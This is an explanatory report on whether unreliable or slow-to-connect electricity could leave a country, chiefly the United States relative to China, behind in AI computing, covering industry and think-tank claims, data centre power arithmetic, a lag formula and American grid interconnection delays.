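# Whether unreliable electricity can put a country at a strategic disadvantage in AI

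## The claim, and what must be true for it to hold

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night. The largest need as much power as a big city, and companies plan sites several times larger. Many executives, analysts and officials, most of them American, have concluded that a country that cannot supply enough power, or cannot supply it quickly, will have less computing capacity ("compute") than its rivals. They expect such a country to train and run weaker AI, and so to lose ground economically and militarily. They are nearly always comparing the United States with China.

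### Who makes the claim

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own data centres, told the financier Larry Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor in deploying AI. Musk said that chip production was rising exponentially while electricity supply grew by a few per cent a year. Soon, perhaps before the end of 2026, manufacturers would be making "more chips than we can turn on". He made an exception for China, whose growth in electricity he called tremendous, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*, Samantha Gross, who directs energy security research at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly said that the availability of power, rather than chips, sets the pace for American developers.

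Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he compared China and the United States layer by layer. He said China had twice as much energy, but the United States was generations ahead in chips. He also said China built faster, whereas an American data centre took about three years from groundbreaking to a running machine. The best American models were about six months ahead, in his estimate, but China led in models that anyone can download, and its public was much more ready to use AI. Three months later, in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), Huang went further and called energy the "binding constraint"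 on how much intelligence the whole system can produce.

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output now, so that adding more of any other input changes little. Huang's cake analogy does not show that energy is one, because every layer is indispensable, including chips, and an indispensable input can still be plentiful. Musk was also promoting solar factories and solar-powered satellites in the Davos conversation, and Nvidia's sales depend on customers having power for its chips. It is therefore useful that analysts who sell neither solar equipment nor chips have argued directly that energy is scarce.

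CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025, treats AI as the product of chips, data and electricity, and assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for electricity, and care much less about the price. The paper adds that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power for the chips they already owned. A later CSIS paper, *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, generalizes the premise into a rule that AI capability scales with available power. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have made versions of the argument to the US government.

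The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, had made the case a year earlier, in a series on building computing infrastructure in America. In the opening piece, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), IFP observed that available power was fast becoming the binding constraint on construction. In the second, it estimated that staying at the front of AI would probably require clusters of chips drawing five gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, within five years. AI data centres worldwide might need over 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generation was forecast to grow by only 30 GW. The first figure is global and the second is American, so the difference of 100 GW is not an American shortfall. IFP concluded that on current trends most new AI data centres would be built outside the United States. It argued that this should concern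 the American government because whoever has the biggest data centres captures much of the economic value, a government has little oversight of models trained elsewhere, and American agencies can better protect a valuable model from theft if it is on American soil.

In early 2025 Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, at the research institute RAND, extended the warning in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*. They projected that AI would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if chip supply kept growing exponentially, according to the key findings reproduced in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The paper said that bottlenecks might compel American companies to move data centres abroad, and that countries with more compute could deploy AI at larger scale and perhaps gain economic and military advantages. RAND described a risk under an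 assumed growth rate and called for more research on the bottlenecks, whereas Musk, a year later, described something close to a fact.

### What an AI data centre does with electricity

AI data centres do their computing on accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers pack them close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data at high speed. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, too much for air to carry away from so small a space, so operators run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. Operators measure the overhead of cooling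 and power delivery by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power draw divided by the draw of its computing equipment. IFP put the average PUE in 2024 at a little over 1.5 and Google's at 1.1.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing vast quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Recent training runs for the most advanced models involve around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Inference means running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. A short question to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, though AI agents that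 work through long tasks use far more. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, inference and the experiments that precede a final training run.

Training is the harder load to supply. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large run can last for months, with each group of chips averaging 70 to 80 per cent of its rated maximum power throughout. Demand is steady from hour to hour, but each group's draw can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and all the groups jump together, which strains the local grid. The chips also exchange results continually, so a delay in one part of the cluster holds up the rest.

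Inference needs only tens of chips at a time, and companies can spread it over many sites. IFP and Epoch AI disagree about how far those sites can be from users. IFP expected inference to stay near customers to keep delays short. Epoch AI counters that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a long answer. For chatbots and similar uses, Epoch AI's arithmetic is persuasive, and it means that much inference, too, can be done wherever there is power, including in another country.

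### How the power arrives, and how to count it

Most data centres take their electricity from a grid. Power plants feed electricity into the grid, transformers raise the voltage so that transmission lines can carry it over long distances, and substations lower the voltage again near the customer. A large data centre needs heavy transformers and switchgear, and sometimes a new substation. On-site batteries and diesel generators take over when the supply fails. Some companies also build a data centre's main power plant on site, which is called behind-the-meter power.

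A grid stores little electricity, so its operators must match generation to consumption at every moment. They plan for the hour of highest demand, and do so region by region because the lines between regions have limited capacity. Surplus power a thousand kilometres away may therefore not reach a given site.

Capacity is the most power a plant can supply at one moment, measured in megawatts or gigawatts, while energy is the amount of electricity it delivers over time, measured in kilowatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh). In *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the example of a 100-megawatt plant that generates 2,400 megawatt-hours by running at full capacity for 24 hours. Few plants run at full capacity all the time. Grand Coulee Dam, on the Columbia River, has a capacity of 6,595 megawatts, but the Northwest Power and Conservation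 Council puts its average output at 2,732 megawatts. Its capacity factor, which is average output as a share of the maximum, is about 41 per cent.

The best-known measure of AI's size is Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of power capacity, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The result is the most power the chips could draw together. Because the estimate counts all chips sold, whether or not anyone has switched them on, it can't be used to check whether Musk's idle chips exist.

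One gigawatt drawn all year comes to 8.76 TWh, and 30 GW to about 263 TWh. Actual consumption in 2025 was lower, since the fleet reached 30 GW only at the end of the year and rarely runs at its maximum. According to International Energy Agency figures in TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*, all data centres worldwide, AI or not, used 485 TWh in 2025 and are projected to use 950 TWh in 2030.

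Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW equals about 5 per cent of the electricity the United States generated in 2024 and 2.5 per cent of China's, but 25 per cent of Japan's, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Most countries could not host a large part of the world's AI on their present supply, which is one reason the argument centres on the United States and China. AI's power use is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power of the computing equipment in the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. RAND's figure of 68 GW for 2027 requires little more than one doubling of the 2025 total.

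### Four conditions

Slow grid connections in places like Virginia can shift the balance of power between countries only if four conditions all hold: electricity is the binding constraint on compute, companies cannot get around the shortage in time, nothing else holds the rival country back more, and the resulting delay matters to the countries' relative power. The following sections test these conditions.

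The AI compute a country can run is limited by the number of chips it has or the number its available power can run, whichever is smaller. If it has fewer chips than it can power, another power station adds no compute. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs needs about 131 megawatts at its peak, or 1.31 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of everything else on the site. At that rate, a gigawatt can run about 760,000 of them. Finished chips sitting unused for lack of electricity would be strong evidence that power is the limit. CSIS said in March 2025 that this was already happening, but Musk said ten months later that it was about to happen.

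A shortage on the public grid also need not cause a shortage for AI, because companies can generate their own power, agree to cut their draw for the few hours when the grid is strained, or divide a training run among several sites. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably keep up, because electricity costs little next to the chips, and an operator who can pay for the chips can usually pay for power as well. But the condition depends on how soon power is available, and spending more does not always make it available sooner. Building abroad solves the company's problem but, by IFP's reasoning about oversight and theft, leaves the government's unsolved.

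Disadvantage is relative, so a rival's bottlenecks matter as much as a country's own. Electricity helps a country's AI only to the extent that it has accelerators to power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists the difficulty of adding power among the threats to the American lead, but also notes that China cannot import the leading American chips and relies on inferior ones. Huang's comparison similarly puts one country ahead on energy and the other ahead on chips.

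People who make this argument give the least attention to its last step, from delay to disadvantage. A company that opens a data centre a year late loses revenue, perhaps a lot, but the state loses something only if the delay leaves its AI far enough behind a rival's, for long enough, to affect its economic, military or diplomatic power. Huang thinks this could happen because, by his account, Britain invented electricity but the United States applied it faster and more widely and gained more from it. His argument concerns the use of AI across an economy, and so inference at least as much as training. IFP's worries about oversight and theft are chiefly about training, so a shortage could do one kind of harm without the other.

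The argument needs all four conditions to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* argues that a country that can support advanced computing with reliable power will be better placed to lead. "Reliable" can mean three things here, and a country may do well on one and badly on another.

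Reliable electricity can mean having enough generation to meet the highest demand, with a margin for breakdowns, which engineers call resource adequacy. Total capacity is a poor guide to it because some plants are more likely than others to be producing when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 95 per cent of nuclear capacity towards meeting peak demand, 84 per cent of coal, 78 per cent of gas, 34 per cent of onshore wind and 13 per cent of solar. At those rates, a grid needs about 6.5 GW of solar to replace the peak contribution of 1 GW of coal. CSIS applied PJM's rates to the whole country, a method it admits is rough, and found that although total American capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, the part that counts at the peak had stagnated or even shrunk.

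It can also mean that power comes soon enough. This is measured by time to power, the wait from a project's approval until its chips are running on a working supply. A country may generate plenty of electricity in total while a particular site waits years for a line or a transformer.

In everyday speech, reliable power is power that does not fail. Data centres need especially reliable power because an interruption can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. The strictest industry grade allows 0.005 per cent downtime, or about 26 minutes a year. Reliability in this sense overlaps with adequacy when spare capacity runs low, as in the shortfalls that CSIS lists in California in 2020, Texas in 2021 and the American southeast in 2022. But Musk, Huang and CSIS are mainly concerned with how much power a country can add and how fast. A developer who waits five years to connect to a grid that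 almost never fails has the problem they describe, though few people outside the industry would call that grid unreliable.

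## How a shortage of power becomes a shortage of computing, and then a delay

A power shortage affects AI only by limiting how many chips a country can run. To estimate the delay, one works out how much computing the missing power would have supported, and then how long the country would need to make that up at the current rate of growth. The estimate depends heavily on what one counts as a data centre's power and which growth rate one uses.

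### From a gigawatt to operations per second

The conversion from power to compute takes two lines:

usable accelerators = site power ÷ all-in power per accelerator

compute = usable accelerators × operations per second × utilisation

All-in power is the chip's own draw plus its share of the power used by the servers, networking and cooling around it. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and large training runs typically reach only 30 to 40 per cent. That range comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works with electricity companies.

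A site in Abilene, Texas, is the first in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate building programme. Each of its eight buildings holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the power for each building's servers and network (the "IT power") at 103 megawatts. The first two buildings therefore run about 100,000 GPUs on 206 megawatts, or 2.06 kilowatts per GPU, before cooling and electrical losses. If those add 40 per cent at peak, Epoch AI's usual assumption, the two buildings need about 288 megawatts, or about 2.9 kilowatts per GPU.

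At that rate a 1 GW site can run about 347,000 GPUs. Abilene's published totals imply that each GPU can do about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on paper, using the low-precision (8-bit) numbers that developers have begun to adopt for training. The whole site could do about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on paper, or about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> at 35 per cent utilisation. Over 100 days, a common length for a large training run, it would do roughly 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI's highest estimate for any training run is about a tenth of that, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. With the 16-bit numbers that most developers used until recently, the site would do about half as many operations.

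GPUs take only about 41 per cent of an AI data centre's power at full load. The rest of each server (ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips) takes about 22 per cent, network switches and management computers 9 per cent, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses nearly 29 per cent. Epoch AI calculated the GPU share by multiplying three overhead factors, mostly taken from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for the network and 1.4 for cooling and losses. Each watt of GPU power therefore needs 2.44 watts at the site.

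Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* reports a higher estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA), that GPUs can use 50 to 60 per cent of the energy in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. Better cooling explains much of the difference. For companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and losses add about 20 per cent at peak, and using that figure in Epoch's own calculation raises the GPUs' share to 48 per cent. The same change would let the 1 GW site run about 405,000 GPUs, a sixth more, without a new power station. However, cooling that uses less electricity can use more water. At least six of the seven American Stargate sites use closed cooling loops, which evaporate no water but need more electricity, especially in a Texan summer.

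Confusing IT power with total power can produce a larger error than many of the shortages under debate. The developer of another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, lists its IT power as 1.4 GW, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts its total power at about 2 GW. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much of a site is running. The same report first estimated that Abilene had 0.6 GW in operation, based on the view that four buildings were working. Oracle, which owns the chips there, then said that 0.2 GW was operational, and Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW.

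### Why better chips have not reduced demand

The energy efficiency of leading accelerators rises by about 40 per cent a year, doubling about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The evidence for the exact rate is thin. According to EPRI, the figure comes from nine widely used chips released since 2019 and has a plausible range of 30 to 60 per cent, while a broader set of 47 chips going back to 2010 improved by only 26 per cent a year.

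Comparing two working sites gives a result in between. When xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in September 2024, it ran 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs on about 150 megawatts. Abilene's first 100,000 GPUs, which started running about a year later, need nearly twice the power but can do about two and a half times as much computing, or about a third more per watt.

Demand has grown much faster than that. Using the hardware that developers disclosed, EPRI estimated that the power used to train the largest models of each period had grown about 2.1-fold a year for 15 years. OpenAI's GPT-4 trained on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and Grok 3, released two years later, used the 150 megawatts at Memphis.

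Estimates for single sites depend less on disclosure. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power of their servers where it knows both, and otherwise infers the power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures. About 80 per cent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the largest was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic and had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power.

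| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per watt, leading chips | 1.4× | 2 years | Epoch AI, chip specifications |
| Power of the largest training runs | 2.1× | 11 months | EPRI, disclosed hardware |
| IT power of the largest single site | 2.3× | 10 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Compute sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI, chip sales since 2024 |
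| Compute of the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI, since August 2024 |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4.2× to 5× | 5 to 6 months | EPRI and Epoch AI |

The two rows on the largest single site support the efficiency figure. If a site's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and its power 2.3-fold, its compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold.

EPRI uses similar arithmetic to forecast the power needed for a single training run. It divides the yearly growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency and the growth in run length, because a longer run can do the same work on fewer chips. At past rates, that is 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3-fold a year. EPRI expects power to grow somewhat faster from now on, by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, because runs cannot keep getting longer. Many already last about 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would achieve less than one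 that started later with better chips and methods and finished on the same day. EPRI forecasts that the largest run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The lower half of that range looks more plausible than the upper half. New Carlisle already has enough power for a 1 GW run, although its owner may prefer to divide the site among several jobs. But EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply 10 GW to a single run, and it considered its highest growth rates the least likely.

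More efficient chips have not reduced demand for power, because companies have spent the savings on more computing. Compute per dollar has improved by about 30 per cent a year, nearly as fast as compute per watt. A company that spends the same sum on new chips each year therefore needs only about 7 per cent less power for them than for the previous year's chips, and spending has risen. The largest cloud companies planned to spend $371 billion on AI data centres in 2025, 44 per cent more than the year before. Ostrovsky attributes the growth to larger models, which can do more and so attract more customers. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and about a billion in June 2026.

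Where power is scarce, better chips may do even less to reduce demand. An operator with a fixed 500 megawatts and a queue of customers will use all 500 megawatts however efficient its chips are, and will sell any extra computing. There are also fewer easy savings left than in earlier decades, when businesses cut waste by moving from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies began in such data centres. Further gains must therefore come from chips, models, software and scheduling. Even eliminating Google's cooling and other overheads would save only about 9 per cent of its power.

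### Watt's Law

Watt's Law is the rule that AI capability scales with available power. Its full form also includes the efficiency of the whole system, which CSIS proposed to measure in tokens per joule. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, that a language model reads or writes, and a joule is one watt for one second. Watts multiplied by tokens per joule give tokens per second, so the law is true by definition as a statement about output. CSIS describes it as a rule of thumb rather than a law of physics.

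Tokens are a useful unit because they measure finished work, whereas operations per second measure what a chip could do on paper. Token output also rises with faster memory, better software and better scheduling, which can matter as much as the chips' arithmetic. CSIS compares the flow of data to a conveyor belt. If it slows, the machines stand idle but keep using electricity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The formula at the start of this section can account for the difference only as higher utilisation.

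Tokens are a poor measure of capability, though. A small, weak model produces far more of them per joule than a large, strong one, so a country that switched all its data centres to small models would score very well under Watt's Law.

The law can't establish CSIS's wider claim that power is the binding constraint, because it assumes that chips are available. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey by electrical engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark, also names the availability of energy and grid connections as the main constraint on new AI data centres. EPRI was less sure in August 2025, and took developers' plans for gigawatt sites within a few years as some evidence that power was not yet limiting the size of training runs.

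Watt's Law shows that efficiency can substitute for power. A country with 20 per cent less electricity for AI can produce as many tokens as its rival if it gets 25 per cent more from each joule. Conversely, a country whose chips do less work per watt needs more electricity to match its rival. If chip efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, a 25 per cent gain takes about eight months. But the rival's chips improve too if both countries can buy them, so only an efficiency advantage that the rival lacks will close the gap.

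### From a shortfall to a number of months

Suppose a country's compute doubles every T months, and a shortage of power leaves it with only a fraction f of the compute it had planned to have by now. To reach the planned amount it must grow by a factor of 1/f, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) doublings. Its lag is therefore

lag = T × log<sub>2</sub>(1/f)

A shortfall of 20 per cent makes f 0.8 and 1/f 1.25. The base-2 logarithm of 1.25 is 0.32, so the country is about a third of a doubling behind. The lag is 3.9 months if compute doubles every twelve months, and 3.2 months if it doubles every ten.

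| Shortfall | Doubling every 12 months | Every 10 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 3.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 20 months | 14 months |

The power used by training runs doubles roughly every twelve months, and the power used by the largest site roughly every ten. Using these doubling times for compute overstates the lag, because it assumes that chips stop improving. Each new gigawatt runs better chips than the last, so the largest site's compute doubles every seven months, and at that rate a 20 per cent shortfall puts the country 2.3 months behind. The shortage is no milder for the shorter lag, because the country still has a fifth less compute in every column, and its rival gains more each month when growth is faster.

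Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. A single 20 per cent shortfall causes a delay at most about as long as this existing gap between the industry's products.

All this assumes that the country loses a fifth of its compute once and then grows as fast as before. Slower growth is more serious. If one country's compute doubles every year and another's grows only 1.6-fold, the slower country ends the first year with 80 per cent of the faster one's compute, the amount the faster one had 3.9 months earlier. This lag grows by another 3.9 months each year. After three years, the slower country has 51 per cent as much compute as its rival and is 11.6 months behind. It would need longer than that, about 17 months, to reach its rival's present level, because its own compute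 grows more slowly. After five years, the lag would be more than a year and a half.

So the cause of a shortage matters a great deal. A late transformer causes a lag that stays the same or disappears once the equipment arrives, but if a country's grid grows more slowly than its rival's year after year, the lag increases for as long as the difference in growth lasts.

The formula can also convert a delay into a shortfall. If every new data centre in a country opened a year late, and planned compute doubled every ten months, the country would have only 44 per cent of the compute it had planned. If only a quarter of planned capacity were a year late and the rest arrived on time, the country would have 86 per cent of its planned compute and be just over two months behind. Long waits at particular sites can therefore affect the national total much less than reports of them suggest.

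The size of the shortfall in all these examples depends on how much capacity was planned. In August 2025 EPRI thought that American AI data centres could need more than 50 GW by 2030. Eleven months later Ostrovsky wrote that they could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continued. A country that supplied 80 GW would fall 20 per cent short of the later figure but comfortably exceed the earlier one. A rival's actual compute is a better benchmark than a forecast for comparing countries.

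### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes steady growth as well as spare chips for the missing power, and growth has already slowed once. The compute that chipmakers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since then. At the 2023 rate, a country that missed a fifth of its planned additions would be a month and a half behind. At the later rate, it would be almost three months behind. EPRI thinks the growth of training compute will almost certainly have slowed by the 2030s, which would make the delay from any given shortfall longer. If growth stopped, a country that was a fifth short would remain so.

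New compute also arrives in large blocks. Abilene had 206 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025, 412 in May 2026, 618 in September and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 824 in November. A lag of two or three months is about as long as the wait between one group of buildings and the next, so the delivery of a single group can create or erase a lag of that size at one site.

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and what AI can do. EPRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given result falls by about two-thirds each year. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and algorithms make each operation three times as useful, effective compute grows more than twelvefold, and a 20 per cent shortfall in compute causes a delay of only about a month. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched or beat Meta's earlier Llama 3 405B on standard tests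 with about a tenth of the training compute and about 3 megawatts of power. At 4.2-fold growth a year, having a tenth of the compute would, judged by compute alone, mean a lag of 19 months.

Still, a better algorithm narrows the gap between two countries only while the rival lacks it. Finding one also takes compute. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. A country short of power may therefore discover fewer of the improvements that could have made up for the shortage, in which case the formula understates its lag.

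Developers can also choose which work to cut when compute is short. EPRI quotes a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on compute for training in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. If such a company lost a fifth of its compute, it could avoid delaying its training runs by cutting inference alone, by 60 per cent. If it cut research as well, it would have to reduce each by 40 per cent.

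A country has similar choices. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models, so those developers could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for capacity. Training is harder to protect when the country has enough power in total but no single site has enough for a training run, unless developers can spread the run across several sites.

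Moving compute from inference to training now leaves more customers waiting, because by mid-2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A country that protects its training runs this way keeps up in model quality but falls behind in using AI, which matters more if Huang is right that countries gain most from applying it widely.

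## Why connecting a data centre to the American grid takes years

Companies can design and build a data centre in six to twelve months, but the transmission lines to supply it typically take five to ten years. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, written at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy. One developer recalled that a few years ago his company could get electricity almost anywhere in the country within a year. Now the necessary upgrades and the connection may take five to seven years or more.

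### From request to switch-on

A company that wants 500 megawatts for a data centre in Texas finds land and applies to the local utility, which owns the wires. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, the company must prove that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for studies, and disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in the state.

Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If the extra load would push any line or transformer past its limit, they list the upgrades needed and estimate the cost. They also need to know how fast the site's power use will rise and fall, and how much backup it requires. In a further study, they work out how to physically connect the site. The company receives a bill after each study and can withdraw after either one.

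If the company goes ahead, it signs an agreement and puts up money for the upgrades. The utility then orders transformers and switchgear, builds or enlarges a substation, and strengthens any lines that would overload, some of which may be far from the site. A company that chose a site with spare capacity nearby may need only the substation, so two similar projects in the same state can have very different waits.

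Finally, the utility tests the equipment and energises the substation, and the company switches on its buildings one after another. The company can construct them while the utility works on the grid, so a late substation can leave a finished data centre without power.

### Two waits that are easy to confuse

The best-known figure for American grid delays, about five years, is for power plants. It measures the time from when a new plant asks to join the interconnection queue until it starts selling electricity. According to the magazine essay *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026), the median wait was less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. More than half of that time passes before construction of grid upgrades begins. For interconnection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months.

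That queue is for power plants, not data centres. Until recently, most utilities had no formal queue for large consumers and handled each request separately. Powell and colleagues found little public information on which projects had applied, how large they were or how they were progressing. Estimates of data centres' waits are therefore much rougher than those for plants, and come largely from developers and utilities. They usually range from one to three years. The consultancy KPMG puts the wait at up to four years for large consumers generally, and CSIS at up to seven in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market.

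| Who is waiting | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants built 2000–2007 | under 2 years | Quartz (2026) |
| Power plants built 2018–2024 | over 4 years | Quartz |
| Power plants connected in the first half of 2026 | 4.8 years (median) | Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) |
| Power plants in PJM's region, 2025 | over 8 years (average) | RMI, a clean energy research group, in Quartz |
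| Large consumers | up to 4 years | KPMG |
| Data centres in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |

AI companies usually wait less time for power than the five years that power plants wait to connect to the grid. But slow connections for plants eventually delay electricity customers too. CSIS argues that every new gigawatt of data centre demand now needs a matching gigawatt of dependable generation in the same planning region. If the plants are still waiting to connect, the utility cannot promise the power, even to a customer next to a suitable line.

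### What causes the delay

Many of the requests are for projects that nobody will build. ERCOT, which operates the grid serving most of Texas, had about 56 GW of large consumers in its queue in 2024. By November 2026 it had 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the load in the queue would not come. Some analysts think companies will build only one data centre for every ten requests. Even at that rate, the Texan queue would still add about 47 GW of demand, or about half the grid's present peak.

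Developers apply for more grid connections than they need because they don't know which utility will be quickest. They ask several and build where they first get a good answer. Applying also costs little. ERCOT's refundable study deposit for a consumer of more than 75 megawatts was $14,000, and even the $100,000 fee in the new law is negligible for a campus like Abilene, which will cost well over $40 billion.

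Surplus requests waste the engineers' time and do more damage when developers withdraw them. If a developer withdraws after the engineers have assigned a new line to its project, the engineers may have to repeat their studies of later projects, because those studies assumed the line would exist. One 242-megawatt wind farm was already running when a repeated study raised its share of the cost of upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million. Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests they have made for power plants since 2000. By Interconnection.fyi's count, 733 GW of plants left the queues in 2025, and another 245 GW left in the first half of 2026. S&P Global (2026) still found 1,740 GW waiting in June, more than the combined capacity of every power plant in the country.

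Utilities cannot easily tell which requests for power are serious. In a survey of 24 utilities, ten included the full capacity that data centres had requested in their demand forecasts, eight included a reduced amount, and six left the requests out. A utility that underestimates demand may run short of power. If it overestimates demand, it builds equipment that nobody needs, and regulators may refuse to let it recover the cost from customers.

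Real projects then face a shortage of transmission lines. American companies once added about 2,000 miles of high-voltage lines a year, but the rate has fallen to about 700. Power plant developers cited transmission construction more often than any other reason for their projects running late. Where lines are full, operators must also run expensive plants near customers while cheaper ones farther away stand idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45 per cent more than in 2022.

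Large transformers take two to five years to arrive, and American buyers depend heavily on imports for them. A data centre needs them at its own substation, and may also have to wait for the ones its utility needs elsewhere. Better queue rules cannot remove this delay, because a project may still have to wait years for transformers after the utility approves it.

No single authority can order a transmission line built. The regional grid operator plans the line, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves what its owner may charge for transmission. States decide the route and how the cost is passed on to household bills. A line through three states needs the consent of all three, and the middle state may see little benefit in hosting towers for a data centre in another state. Landowners and local governments can also object.

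### Local opposition and pauses

Residents complain about noise, pollution and water, but the cost of electricity has made the dispute national. *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 CSIS analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, reports that wholesale prices have risen by as much as 267 per cent in areas around data centres. In PJM's 2025 auction, electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion to secure enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress attributes much of the increase to the slow connection queue, and cites an estimate that the bill would have been 63 per cent lower if 30 per cent of the renewable projects in it had been connected.

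In July 2026 New York State imposed a one-year pause on certain hyperscale data centres, the industry's largest class. Texas had attracted developers by making it easy to build, but in August Governor Greg Abbott effectively froze new grid connections for data centres while ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, audited its queue of connection requests. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including permits for their gas plants. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

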